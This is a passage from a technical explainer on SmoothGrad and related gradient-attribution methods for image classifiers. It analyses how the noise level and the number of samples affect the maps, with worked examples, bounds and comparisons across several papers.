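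In real classifiers, a small perturbation can move an input out of its linear region. In the straight-line experiment of Smilkov and colleagues, a perturbation with a standard deviation of 0.01 made one pixel's derivatives vary widely. For a smooth map, the noisy copies must also reach regions whose gradients differ enough to cancel. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* compared maps at σ = 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 and settled on 5% to 20% of the pixel range, close to the usual recommendation of 10% to 20%. The comparison was visual, and its maps showed which parts of a training image influenced a prediction, so it is only indirect evidence about class-score maps.

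### Too much noise

At σ = 50% of the pixel range, the noise obscures most images. Even a high-contrast image, with pixel values spread evenly over the whole range, has a standard deviation of 29%, so the noise has three times its variance. The classifier may assign many of the noisy copies to another class, while SmoothGrad still differentiates the score of the original class. The result is a correct gradient of the smoothed model, but it mostly reflects how the classifier responds to noise.

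As the noise level σ grows, the averaged gradient map of a ReLU network approaches a single map shared by all images. The network has finitely many linear regions, so a straight line from the image in any direction eventually enters one region and stays there. For almost every direction, this final region is the same wherever the line starts. As σ grows, nearly all noisy copies of the image land in these final regions, so in the limit their average gradient does not depend on the image.

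Too much noise can reverse the sign of an attribution. In the single-input example, the slope is 0 far to the left and −1 far to the right, so the averaged slope approaches −½ at every x as σ grows. At x = 0.5, the plain slope is 1, but the average with σ = 10 is −0.44.

One way to find the upper end of the usable noise range is to track the classifier's predictive entropy, which is high when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over the classes. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* did this with ResNet-50. Entropy first rose with the noise, as expected. It then levelled off on Food101, a collection of food photographs, but fell on ImageNet, where the network became more confident even though the images contained less information.

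The paper attributes this partly to inputs outside the range of the training data and partly to class scores growing with the size of the input. The second cause fits the straight-line argument, since the scores change linearly with distance in the outer regions. The maps also looked worse once the anomaly began, so the paper sets its maximum noise just before that point and calls it σ = 1. Its noise levels are fractions of this maximum, not percentages of the pixel range.

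### Noise as a filter on the score

What happens between the extremes is easiest to see by treating the score as a sum of ripples. Suppose that only one pixel's value $x$ changes and that the score contains a ripple $a\sin(\omega x)$, where $a$ is its height and ω its frequency. Differentiation multiplies the height by ω, and Gaussian averaging multiplies it by $e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$, as in the earlier ripple example. The height of the ripple in the SmoothGrad attribution is therefore

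$$a\,\omega\,e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$$

Among ripples of equal height, the one that contributes most to the averaged gradient has angular frequency ω = 1/σ, or a wavelength of 2πσ (about 6.3σ). That wavelength is 63% of the pixel range when σ is 10% of the range, and about 6% when σ is 1%.

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* describes SmoothGrad as a band-pass filter, meaning one that favours a middle range of frequencies. Differentiation sets the lower end of the band by weakening slow ripples relative to rapid ones, as it also does in the plain gradient map, while noise sets the upper end and only removes rapid variation. Raising σ therefore never strengthens a slow ripple, though it can make one stand out by removing the rapid ripples that hid it. A linear trend passes through at full strength at any noise level.

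The paper's analysis treats each pixel separately, but SmoothGrad adds noise to all of them together. For a ripple that depends on many pixels, $\sin(k_1x_1 + k_2x_2 + \dots)$, the derivative with respect to pixel $i$ carries the factor $k_i$, but the damping depends on all the frequencies:

$$k_i\,e^{-\sigma^2(k_1^2+k_2^2+\dots)/2}$$

A ripple with a frequency of 0.1 along each of 10,000 pixels is damped as strongly as a ripple with a frequency of 10 along a single pixel. Averaging over noise with σ = 0.3 reduces the ripple to about 1% of its height, although noise on any one of the pixels alone would hardly affect it. A pixel's attribution can therefore vanish because of noise on other pixels.

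These frequencies describe how the score changes as pixel values change, unlike spatial frequencies, which describe how fine the detail in a picture is. For example, a large patch of plain sky can have a high frequency in the first sense if the score rises and falls several times as the patch brightens, while a fine checkerboard can have a low one if the score depends on it almost linearly. The two kinds of frequency often go together in practice, but this comes from the trained networks and the photographs, not from the averaging. The paper reports that networks tend to respond with high frequency to fine spatial detail, and Mehrpanah and colleagues link fine grain in the map to sharp transitions in the network.

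Any noise with a probability density suppresses sufficiently rapid ripples, but some kinds also invert them. Uniform noise between $-r$ and $r$ multiplies a ripple of angular frequency $\omega$ by $\sin(\omega r)/(\omega r)$, which is negative when $\omega r$ lies between $\pi$ and $2\pi$. Gaussian noise always multiplies by a positive factor, so a single ripple keeps its sign at every noise level.

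Integrated Gradients averages gradients uniformly along a line. The paper shows that the sign of this average can change with the line's length, and concludes that a negative sign need not mean a negative contribution. But a shorter line starts at a different point, which changes the baseline. If the score depends on one pixel, the average slope is the score difference between the line's ends divided by the distance between them, so the sign is correct for the baseline in use.

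### Rankings that change with the noise level

SmoothGrad can change the sign of an attribution when slow and rapid variations in the score have opposite slopes. At x = 0, the score sin(x) − 0.2·sin(10x) has slope 1 − 2 = −1. With noise of σ = 0.2, the slow part's average slope is 0.98, while the rapid part's shrinks from −2 to −0.27, so the total is +0.71. The paper shows pixels in SmoothGrad maps of ResNet-50 whose signs change in this way as the noise increases.

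The order of two pixels can change too. The paper's proof of this for SmoothGrad-Squared uses the filter

$$\nu^2 e^{-8\pi^2\sigma^2\nu^2}$$

ν is the frequency in cycles per unit of pixel value, so ω = 2πν. The filter multiplies the score's power spectrum, which is the squared strength of each frequency. The filter peaks at a wavelength of about 8.9σ, so a larger σ shifts it towards lower frequencies. The proof compares two pixels with equal total power at different frequencies. The higher-frequency pixel ranks first when σ is small and second when σ is large.

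The filter is not exact, because its derivation confuses a product with a convolution. The average squared derivative multiplies the squared gradient by the noise density at each point, but the derivation evaluates a different integral, in which the gradient is convolved with the square root of that density. For the ripple sin(ωx), the true average is

$$\frac{\omega^2}{2}\left(1+e^{-2\sigma^2\omega^2}\cos 2\omega x\right)$$

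As σ grows, the average squared slope approaches ω²/2, whereas the filter approaches zero. Positive and negative slopes cancel in a signed average, but their squares do not.

The table compares the formulas for the two-pixel score sin(x₁) + sin(10x₂) at x₁ = x₂ = 0. The filter values leave out a constant factor shared by both pixels.

| Quantity | σ = 0.1: x₁ | σ = 0.1: x₂ | σ = 0.3: x₁ | σ = 0.3: x₂ |
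|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed average | 0.995 | 6.07 | 0.956 | 0.11 |
| Filter for the squares | 0.98 | 13.5 | 0.84 | 0.0000015 |
| True average of the squares | 0.99 | 56.8 | 0.92 | 50.0 |

The signed average and the filter both reverse the ranking, but the true average of the squares puts x₂ first at both noise levels. The proof's example therefore fails at this point when the exact average is used, though the earlier example of $x_1^2x_2$ shows that the result is correct. The band-pass account is reliable for signed SmoothGrad but only a loose guide to the squared variant, for which the paper mainly uses it.

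Two signed maps that disagree in this way can both be correct, because they describe different smoothed models. They contradict each other only if someone reads both as rankings of the pixels' importance to the original classifier. According to the paper, choosing σ to get a map that matches one's expectations can lead to this mistake, since for many pairs of pixels, some noise level may give the preferred order.

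### A scale chosen by cosine similarity

To replace this judgement, *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* proposes choosing the σ whose filter best matches the classifier's power spectrum. It measures the match by cosine similarity, which compares the shapes of two functions regardless of their overall size. According to the filter formula, the average squared gradient is the inner product of the filter and the spectrum. Dividing by the size of the filter, which is proportional to $\sigma^{-5/2}$, leaves

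$$\text{similarity} \propto \sigma^{5/2}\;\mathbb E\left[\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right)^2\right]$$

The user computes SmoothGrad-Squared at a series of noise levels, adds up the attributions in each map, multiplies each total by $\sigma^{5/2}$, and chooses the noise level with the largest result. The rule needs no labels and can select one σ for a dataset, an image or a single pixel. In the paper, "optimal" means recovering the most information about the classifier, whether or not a person finds it relevant.

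The error in the filter also affects the rule. If noise is simply added to the image, the average squared gradient of a ReLU network generally settles at a positive constant as σ grows, so the product grows without limit, whereas a true cosine similarity cannot exceed 1. The paper notes that added noise is unsuitable for this step and instead uses a weighted average of the image and noise, in which more noise means less image. The σ that the rule selects is therefore a weight in that average and cannot be used directly as the standard deviation in ordinary SmoothGrad.

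The paper's other remedy, SpectralLens, avoids choosing a single noise level by averaging SmoothGrad-Squared maps over levels spread evenly from 0 to the maximum. A companion map, ArgLens, shows the noise level at which each pixel's squared attribution is highest. According to the paper, a low value suggests that the attribution depends on rapid variation in the score, which is more sensitive to noise.

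The paper tests these choices by removing pixels from 10,000 ImageNet images, from highest to lowest attribution, and measuring the area under the curve of the model's output. This area is the deletion score, and a lower score means the output fell faster. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of square patches.

| Method | ResNet-50 deletion score | ViT-B/16 deletion score |
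|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, signed, σ = 10% | 0.179 | 0.213 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, σ = 10% | 0.157 | 0.209 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, σ from the rule | 0.187 | 0.170 |
| SpectralLens | 0.169 | 0.149 |
| Integrated Gradients, signed, without the multiplication by the input | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| The same with squared gradients | 0.168 | 0.186 |

The stated uncertainties range from 0.007 to 0.011. The rule clearly helped on the transformer but clearly did worse than a fixed 10% noise level on ResNet-50. On the transformer, it also raised the insertion score, which measures how fast the output recovers as the top-ranked pixels return, from 0.375 to 0.412. SpectralLens had the best deletion score on the transformer and ranked near the middle on ResNet-50. These results support using the rule as a reproducible convention, but they don't show that it finds the best noise level for every network.

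The table is also limited evidence for squaring before averaging, because the advantage of the squared maps may come from ignoring the sign instead. The paper ranked the signed maps by their negated values, so the first pixels removed were those where brightening most lowers the score. It did not include the absolute value of the signed average, which would have ignored the sign without squaring before averaging.

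### Noise that crosses the decision boundary

In the filter account, noise only removes variation. Bykov and colleagues hypothesize that useful noise also adds a signal from noisy copies of the input near the decision boundary. They found that input noise at the recommended 10% to 20% significantly lowered the classifier's accuracy, so some copies do cross the boundary.

A two-class example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, or log-odds of 4.6, and noise shifts the log-odds by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation 3. About 18% of the noisy copies then have log-odds between −2 and 2, close to the boundary at 0. Because the gradient of the probability contains the factor $p(1-p)$, these copies contribute about 70% of the average steepness, which is about five times the steepness at the image itself.

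But greater steepness alone would not improve the map. If the log-odds are a linear function of the pixels, the gradient has the same pattern at every copy, and the copies near the boundary only make the whole map brighter. They help only if the gradient's pattern is more informative near the boundary than at the image.

If the hypothesis is right, large noise has partly the same effect as Integrated Gradients, which also averages in slopes from places where the output is not yet flat. For example, f(x) = min(x, 1) has slope 0 at x = 2. With σ = 0.1, practically no noisy copies fall below 1, where the slope is 1, so the average slope stays at 0. With σ = 1, 16% do, and the average is 0.16. The Integrated Gradients average, taken along the line from 0 to 2, is ½.

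For images, though, the two methods sample very different points. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a uniformly grey image of 150,528 values lies about 194 from the black baseline. Noise with σ = 0.1 has a length of about 39, but its component along the line to the baseline is typically only about 0.1. SmoothGrad therefore almost never samples a noticeably darker image, and its samples can reach a boundary only if that boundary lies within a few σ of the image in some direction.

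The main evidence from Bykov and colleagues comes from adding noise to the weights. They tested several networks on handwritten digits pasted onto photographs. As the noise increased, the maps located the digit better until the networks had lost about 5% of their accuracy above chance, after which the maps got worse. This agrees with the hypothesis, but we would expect the same result if noise first smooths the gradient and then destroys the model. At a loss of 5%, most predictions have not changed, so most altered networks still put the image on the correct side of the boundary.

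The FusionGrad recipe suggests the same for input noise. It fixes the input noise at 10% and then increases the weight noise until the total accuracy loss reaches about 5%. This can work only if 10% input noise alone lowers accuracy by no more than about 5%. On the data for which the recipe was designed, noisy copies at the lower end of the recommended range must therefore cross the decision boundary fairly rarely.

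Several experiments could separate the two explanations:

- **Split the copies.** At a fixed σ, average the gradients of copies near the boundary and copies far from it separately, with equal numbers in each group. The hypothesis predicts that the first group gives the better map.
- **Remove the steepness.** Rescale every gradient map to the same length before averaging. If the benefit of SmoothGrad remains, it cannot come from the extra weight of steep points.
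- **Change the output.** Compare maps of the class probability with maps of the raw score, whose gradient lacks the factor $p(1-p)$. A benefit that appears equally in both does not depend on that factor.
- **Vary the distance.** Find the best σ separately for images close to the boundary and images far from it. If crossing matters, the distant images should need more noise. If only smoothing matters, the best σ should follow the distance over which the gradient varies.

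The last test is the most direct, but it needs an independent measure of which map is best, which the digit images provide. The toy example of Bykov and colleagues is a useful control because SmoothGrad leaves the plain gradient unchanged in parts of the two-dimensional input space where that gradient is constant. Under either explanation, noise has no effect unless it crosses a border between linear regions or reaches a decision boundary.

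### Noise that moves attributions

Both accounts treat noise as changing the strength of each pixel's attribution. Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, argue that noise can also shift the attributions to other places. If a bright spot falls in a different place in each noisy copy's map, SmoothGrad's pixelwise average can spread it over several pixels, even though SmoothGrad does not blur any single map.

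This evidence comes from weather forecasting, not image classification. The model, a network that combines convolutions with attention, predicts the state of the atmosphere over France one hour ahead on a grid with points about 2.5 km apart. For longer forecasts, it takes its own predictions as input. The attribution map shows how predicted rain around Paris depends on the west–east wind at high altitude. Noise was added only to this wind field.

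For noise levels below σ = 0.4, the centre of mass of the attributions moved by 10 to 15 km on average, or four to six grid points, even though the forecast error rose by less than 1%. In forecasts five hours ahead, the shift reached about 115 km.

The paper proposes a mechanism for each of the network's main components. In max-pooling layers, it is the familiar one in which a small change moves the gradient to a neighbouring value. An attention layer computes weights that determine how much each location draws on every other. These weights also appear in the formula for the gradient, so noise that changes them also changes where the gradient goes. The paper describes this analysis as diagnostic rather than formal.

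WassersteinGrad replaces the pixelwise average with an average of positions. It takes the absolute value of each noisy gradient map, rescales the map so that its entries sum to 1, and treats the result as a pile of sand spread over the grid. The Wasserstein distance $W_2$ between two maps measures how far the sand has to travel to turn one into the other, with the cost of each movement growing as the square of the distance. The method then finds the map μ that is closest to all the noisy maps $\mu_k$ together:

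$$\mu^* = \arg\min_{\mu}\sum_{k=1}^{n} W_2^2(\mu,\mu_k)$$

If one map has a single bright pixel at position 10 and another has one at position 14, a pixelwise average gives two pixels of half the brightness, while the Wasserstein average gives one bright pixel at position 12. In practice, the method uses a slightly smoothed version of the Wasserstein distance, which is faster to compute, and takes about twice as long as SmoothGrad.

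Position 12, the midpoint, is a reasonable summary if a single feature moved. But if the two pixels are separate features, such as an animal's eyes, and noise made the model rely on one or the other, the midpoint is a place that neither map marked.

The centre of mass can shift either because attribution moves to new places or because its strength changes at fixed ones. Suppose two fixed pixels hold 60% and 40% of the attribution, and noise reverses the shares. The centre of mass moves, and optimal transport carries a fifth of the total attribution from the first pixel to the second, although only the strengths have changed. Essafouri and colleagues point out that attribution mostly moved to adjacent places in an organised pattern, which favours real displacement but does not prove it.

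The measured benefit is also uneven. On 100 heavy-rain events, the faithfulness score at five hours was 0.762 for WassersteinGrad and 0.757 for SmoothGrad, a difference well within the standard errors of about 0.016. WassersteinGrad was far less sensitive to small changes in the input, by a factor of about 21 on one measure at one hour. But its maps were the least concentrated in the comparison, even though the method is meant to prevent blurring. A second version multiplies the WassersteinGrad map by the plain gradient, which restores the signs and makes the map more concentrated.

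The blurring that WassersteinGrad describes is smoothing bias. The pixelwise average correctly describes the smoothed model but may misplace the features the original model relies on, and more samples cannot correct this. The same effect could occur in image classifiers because they also contain max-pooling and attention layers, but the evidence so far comes from a single weather model.

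## What the number of samples changes

At a fixed noise level σ, increasing the number of samples n tends to bring the computed SmoothGrad map closer to the infinite-sample average, without changing that average. The distance between the two is the sampling error, which shrinks slowly as n grows.

### The size of the sampling error

Let $\mu_i$ be the infinite-sample attribution of pixel $i$, and let $s_i$ be the standard deviation of the pixel's derivative from one noisy copy to the next. The copies are independent, so the variance of their sum is $n s_i^2$. Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n²:

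$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat M_i\big) = \frac{1}{n^2}\cdot n\,s_i^2 = \frac{s_i^2}{n}$$

The typical error of the average, called the standard error, is therefore $s_i/\sqrt n$. Halving it takes four times as many gradients. It is 22% of $s_i$ with 20 samples, the number used in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), 14% with 50 and 3.5% with 800.

Whether such an error matters depends on the size of the average. In the single-input example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1), at x = 0.99 with σ = 0.1, each sample's slope is either 1 or −1. The average is 0.08 and the standard deviation is almost 1. With 50 samples, the standard error is 0.14, larger than the average, and about 24% of runs give the wrong sign. It takes about 625 samples to reduce the standard error to half the average.

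More samples do not remove smoothing bias. If the quantity one wants to know is $\tau_i$, the expected squared error has two parts:

$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat M_i-\tau_i)^2\big] = \underbrace{(\mu_i-\tau_i)^2}_{\text{smoothing bias, squared}} + \underbrace{\frac{s_i^2}{n}}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

If the target is the plain slope in the example, which is 1, the bias is 0.92, and its square already makes up 98% of the expected squared error at n = 50. A larger n would reduce only the variance, which makes up the other 2%.

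The samples used to compute the map also give a standard error for every pixel, without computing more gradients. VarGrad, the variance of the derivatives, estimates $s_i^2$, so dividing it by n and taking the square root gives the standard error. A cruder check is to compute the map twice with different random seeds, because two independent maps typically differ by $\sqrt2$ standard errors. Fixing the seed makes a map reproducible but doesn't make it more accurate.

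Integrated Gradients can converge faster than SmoothGrad. For f(x) = min(x, 1) at x = 2, its error was 0.1 with 20 points and 0.007 with 300, so 15 times as many points cut the error by a factor of 15. The same increase in samples would cut SmoothGrad's sampling error by a factor of only 3.9. Integrated Gradients can space its points evenly because they all lie on one line. SmoothGrad samples across all 150,528 input dimensions, where even a grid with two values per dimension would need $2^{150{,}528}$ points. The advantage of Integrated Gradients shrinks if the gradient jumps many times between neighbouring points on the line, because evenly spaced points are then little better than random ones.

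### A worst-case sample size

How many samples guarantee an accurate map? Agarwal and colleagues give a bound for any function whose gradient never exceeds some length G. Their Proposition 1 says that if

$$n \ge C\left(\frac{G}{\epsilon}\right)^2\ln\frac{d}{\delta}$$

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the Euclidean distance between the computed map and the infinite-sample map is at most ε. Here d is the number of input dimensions and C is a constant that the paper leaves unspecified, so the result describes how n scales and does not give a number to use. The dimension matters little. With δ = 0.05, going from 11 features to 150,528 multiplies the bound by 2.8.

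The proof bounds each pixel's error separately with a Chernoff bound, which limits the probability that an average of bounded random values is far from its mean. It then adds up the failure probabilities of all d pixels. But it requires each pixel's error to be at most $\epsilon/\sqrt d$. If we know only that a pixel's derivative lies between −G and G, guaranteeing this with the Chernoff bound takes about d times as many samples as the proposition states.

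The proposition is still correct, because we can bound the whole map at once. The variances of all the pixels add up to at most G², so the expected squared distance is at most G²/n. Replacing one sample moves the average by at most 2G/n, and a standard result, McDiarmid's inequality, then shows that it is enough to take

$$n \ge \left(\frac{G}{\epsilon}\right)^2\left(1+\sqrt{2\ln\tfrac1\delta}\right)^2$$

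The number of samples needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the input dimension. About 1,190 samples keep the error to at most a tenth of G with 95% probability, where G is the length of the steepest gradient anywhere. Even that error may be too large, since the averaged map can be much shorter than G.

The noise level σ appears in neither bound. Both arguments use only the fact that every sampled gradient is at most G long, which is true wherever the noisy copies land. The actual variance does depend on σ, as the single-input example at x = 0.99 shows:

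| σ | Average slope | Standard deviation of one sample | Samples for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 1.00 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 54 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 1 | −0.15 | 0.90 | 82 |
| 10 | −0.46 | 0.57 | 33 |

With very weak noise, all copies have the same slope, so a single sample is enough. The variance peaks when the copies divide about evenly between slopes of 1 and −1, and a worst-case bound has to cover this peak. The variance falls again under very strong noise, when nearly all copies land in the two outer regions, whose slopes of 0 and −1 are closer together.

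Agarwal and colleagues also bound the sample size for C-LIME, the regression on model outputs that has the same expected result as SmoothGrad. This bound has an extra factor of d and grows both when σ becomes very large and when σ approaches zero. They suspect that the growth at small σ comes from their worst-case analysis, since they found the opposite trend in their experiments.

### Convergence in small networks

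Agarwal and colleagues used the small tabular networks described earlier, on which SmoothGrad and C-LIME nearly agreed by about 100 samples. In a second test, they made ten slightly altered versions of each input and recorded the largest difference between the original input's explanation and the explanations of the altered versions. For SmoothGrad, this difference levelled off near zero at about 200 samples, fewer than C-LIME needed. With few samples, part of the difference is sampling error, because two maps computed with separate noise would differ even for identical inputs.

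Both tests used a noise variance of 1, which for the two real datasets equals the variance of each standardised feature. On the bankruptcy data, which was also tested with variances of 0.1 and 0.01, the explanations converged faster with less noise. Convergence was slower for a network stopped early in training, at 86% accuracy instead of 96%.

We would expect this effect of σ because these networks use the ELU activation function. ELU resembles a ReLU with a rounded corner, so the networks' gradients change gradually. Over a small neighbourhood, a derivative changes roughly in proportion to the distance moved, so $s_i$ is roughly proportional to σ, and the number of samples needed for a given error is roughly proportional to σ². In that range, cutting the noise variance from 1 to 0.01 would cut the required samples by a factor of about 100.

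The figures of 100 and 200 samples should not be applied to image classifiers, because deep ReLU networks have gradients that jump, and their $s_i$ may be much larger relative to the average. Convergence is also never complete at any number of samples. A curve that looks flat after 100 samples is still falling, but doubling n lowers the error by only 29%.

### Absolute values and the background of the map

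Sampling error has a visible effect because people usually display absolute values. Consider a pixel whose infinite-sample attribution is exactly 0. Its computed average is approximately normal with standard deviation $s/\sqrt n$, sometimes positive and sometimes negative. Its absolute value is never negative, so on average the pixel is displayed with a brightness of

$$\mathbb E\,\big|\hat M\big| = s\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}$$

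For s = 2.1 and n = 50, this is about 0.24. The whole background of the map is therefore faintly bright, and this brightness falls only as $1/\sqrt n$. Keeping the largest of the three colour channels raises the value to 0.39 if the channels' errors are independent.

If the program takes absolute values before averaging, the pixel stays bright however many samples are averaged. Each sample then contributes $|G|$, whose mean is $s\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 1.7, if the derivatives are normally distributed. The table compares this pixel with one whose true average is 0.3 and whose derivatives vary just as much.

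| Samples | Absolute value after averaging: true average 0 | True average 0.3 | Absolute value before averaging: true average 0 | True average 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 1.68 | 1.69 |
| 200 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 1.68 | 1.69 |
| 800 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 1.68 | 1.69 |
| Infinite | 0 | 0.30 | 1.68 | 1.69 |

With the signed average, the difference between the two pixels is as large as its standard error after about 100 samples. Taking absolute values before averaging raises this to about 11,000 samples, because the expected difference is then only 0.017. This makes weak but consistent attributions harder to detect against the spread of the derivatives.

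Extra samples will not darken such a background, and a user who expects them to may wrongly conclude that the model depends on the background in a consistent direction.

### How maps of photographs change with n

*SAM*, by Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, contains the most direct test on photographs. The paper measures how much attribution maps depend on settings that users choose arbitrarily. It used GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and adversarially trained versions of both, with 1,735 ImageNet photographs that all four networks classified correctly. With σ fixed at 0.15, it compared each SmoothGrad map made from 50 samples with maps made from 100, 200, 500 and 800.

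The maps hardly changed for the adversarially trained networks, with similarity scores near the maximum of 1. The ordinary networks scored lower on all three measures: rank correlation, a comparison of edge directions, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness. Their maps often looked stable to the eye even though individual pixels changed. In one example, the total pixel difference between the 50-sample and 800-sample maps was more than five times as large for the ordinary ResNet-50 as for its adversarially trained version.

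The comparison mostly measures the sampling error of the 50-sample map. If the two maps use separate noise, their difference has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{1/50+1/800}$, or 0.146s, and the 50-sample map alone has one of 0.141s. The lower scores for ordinary networks then mean that their gradients vary more, relative to the average, within the same neighbourhood. Scaling the maps for display also adds to the difference, because *SAM* divides each map by its largest absolute value. That value contains sampling error, so a change in one extreme pixel rescales all the others.

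A second experiment in *SAM* compared SmoothGrad maps of an ordinary network with the plain gradient maps of its adversarially trained version. As n rose from 0 (the plain gradient) through 50 to 800, the two became steadily more alike, and average SSIM rose by a factor of up to about 1.4. *SAM* warns that this similarity could mislead users, because the maps come from quite different classifiers.

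Part of this increase has a simple statistical explanation. Sampling error lowers a map's correlation with any other map, so removing it raises the correlation even though the infinite-sample map stays the same. For the ordinary correlation coefficient between signed maps,

$$r_n \approx \frac{r_\infty}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{s^2}{nV}}}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the infinite-sample attributions across pixels and $s^2$ is the typical variance of one pixel's derivative across noisy copies. If $s^2$ is 100 times $V$, the correlation at n = 50 is 58% of its final value and at n = 800 it is 94%, an increase by a factor of 1.6. The step from 0 to 50 is different, because it also introduces the smoothing. So the warning applies to averaging over the neighbourhood, and a large n only makes the resemblance easier to see.

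*SAM* found a similar trend for Integrated Gradients when it averaged the attributions over up to 100 trials, each with its own baseline and 100 points along the line from that baseline to the image. As the number of trials grew, the maps for the ordinary networks became more similar to maps for the adversarially trained networks, which were made by multiplying the plain gradient by the image. Some resemblance was likely anyway, because both kinds of map contain the image, or its difference from a baseline, as a factor.

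### Averaging the nonlinearities instead of the gradients

The error falls slowly as samples are added, so a method that avoids sampling whole gradients could save a lot of computation. Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025) propose one called SmoothDiff in *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations*. They note that SmoothGrad users typically take few samples to limit computation, and report that SmoothDiff is more than 100 times faster.

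The idea follows from the structure of the gradient. In a ReLU network, backpropagation multiplies the weight matrices of the layers together, with a matrix of switches between them:

$$\nabla S_c(x)^\top = w^\top D_L W_L \cdots D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1$$

Each $D_l$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every ReLU that is on and a 0 for every ReLU that is off. The weights are the same for every noisy copy of the image, so the gradient varies only because the $D_l$ change.

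SmoothDiff splits the expected gradient into parts along the network and averages only the derivatives of the nonlinearities. For a ReLU, the expected derivative is the probability that it is on. For example, if its input under the noise is roughly normal with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, this probability is $\Phi(m/\tau)$, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A single backward pass can then use these fractions in place of the zeros and ones:

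$$\mathbb E\big[w^\top D_L W_L \cdots D_1 W_1\big] \approx w^\top\,\mathbb E[D_L]\,W_L \cdots \mathbb E[D_1]\,W_1$$

The cost is that of finding one expected derivative per unit plus one backward pass, instead of n backward passes.

With one hidden layer, the two sides are equal. In the single-input example, the first ReLU is almost certainly on at x = 0.99, and the second is on for 46% of noisy copies. The SmoothGrad value is therefore 1 − 2 × 0.46 = 0.08, with no sampling error.

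With more layers, the formula doesn't account for correlations between ReLUs in different layers. For example, ReLU(ReLU(x)) is the same function as ReLU(x), so its average slope at x = 0 under Gaussian noise is ½. The formula gives ¼ because it multiplies the two ReLUs' expected derivatives, each ½, even though the two always switch on together.

A decomposition of this kind therefore replaces sampling error with an approximation error that extra computation can't remove. If the approximation error is small, a hundredfold speedup is very useful, because reducing sampling error tenfold takes 100 times as many gradients. One can check the approximation error for a particular network by comparing the fast map with a SmoothGrad map on a few images, using several thousand samples for each SmoothGrad map.

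The Semantic Pullbacks in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) also replace hard on-off decisions with softer values computed from a formula, which avoids repeated random evaluations. The paper treats this as complementary to averaging over noise and combines the two in a variant called SmoothPullback.

### Averages of layer-wise relevance maps

Sampling error also depends on which attribution maps are averaged. SmoothLRP averages maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) over noisy copies of the image. LRP starts from the output score and passes it back through the network, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs. In the simplest version, the LRP-β rule with β = 0, each input that raised the unit's value receives a share proportional to its contribution, and the others receive nothing. With β = 1, the positive shares add up to 2 and the negative shares to −1.

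Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, show that these averages converge at the same $1/\sqrt n$ rate as averaged gradients, but with different constants. They use Hoeffding's inequality, according to which an average of values confined to a range of width R is within t of its expectation, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

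$$n \ge \frac{R^2}{2t^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

For gradients, their bound on R is a product that includes the norms of all the weight matrices, so it can be very large. For LRP-β, R does not depend on the weights. It is 1 when β = 0 and $3\cdot4^{L-1}$ for a network of L layers when β = 1, or about 790,000 for ten layers.

In the best case, β = 0, the attributions of all pixels add up to at most 1, so the average attribution over 150,528 inputs is at most 0.0000066. According to the formula, guaranteeing an error no larger than that for a single pixel with 95% probability would still take about 42 billion samples. The constants explain why some maps may converge faster than others, but they are far too loose for choosing n.

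The independence from the weights also comes partly from the units. Doubling the last layer's weights doubles every gradient and its sampling error, so the relative error stays the same, while an LRP map made of shares does not change. Binder and colleagues therefore ran their experiments both with and without rescaling the averaged maps to the same length.

The experiment used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, including a transformer, and measured the distance between two independent averages of 25, 50 or 100 maps each. The table, for ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise, gives the median distance for the gradient-based map divided by that for LRP. The gradient maps are squared before averaging, as in SmoothGrad-Squared.

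| Samples in each average | β = 0, not rescaled | β = 1, not rescaled | β = 0, rescaled | β = 1, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 447 | 69 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 546 | 85 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 655 | 102 | 3.1 | 1.3 |

Rescaling removed most of LRP's apparent advantage, but LRP still converged faster in most comparisons. For the other two networks, the rescaled ratios against the squared gradient ranged from about 3 to 5 with β = 0 and from 1.1 to 2.2 with β = 1.

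The ratios grow with the number of samples, which would not happen if both kinds of average were already shrinking as $1/\sqrt n$. When the comparison is with the gradient multiplied by the image, the ratios stay almost constant, at 337, 338 and 338 for ResNet-50 without rescaling and with β = 0. The other two networks show the same contrast. A likely explanation is that a few noisy copies with very steep gradients dominate the averages of squares, so these averages settle more slowly at the sample sizes people use. If so, SmoothGrad-Squared needs more samples than the signed average to reach the same relative precision.

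Fast convergence alone is not a reason to prefer a map, since a method that always returned the same map would converge after one sample. The supplement to *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* shows that LRP maps become less faithful when β is too high, measured by how quickly the output falls when the highest-ranked pixels are removed first.

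## Choosing the noise level and the number of samples together

Users have to choose the noise level σ and the number of samples n together, because σ affects how much an extra sample helps. For one pixel with a known target value, the expected squared error is again the squared smoothing bias plus the sampling variance, with both now written as functions of σ:

$$\text{error}^2 = b(\sigma)^2 + \frac{s(\sigma)^2}{n}$$

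Here $b$ is the bias and $s$ is the standard deviation of a single sample.

### One pixel worked through

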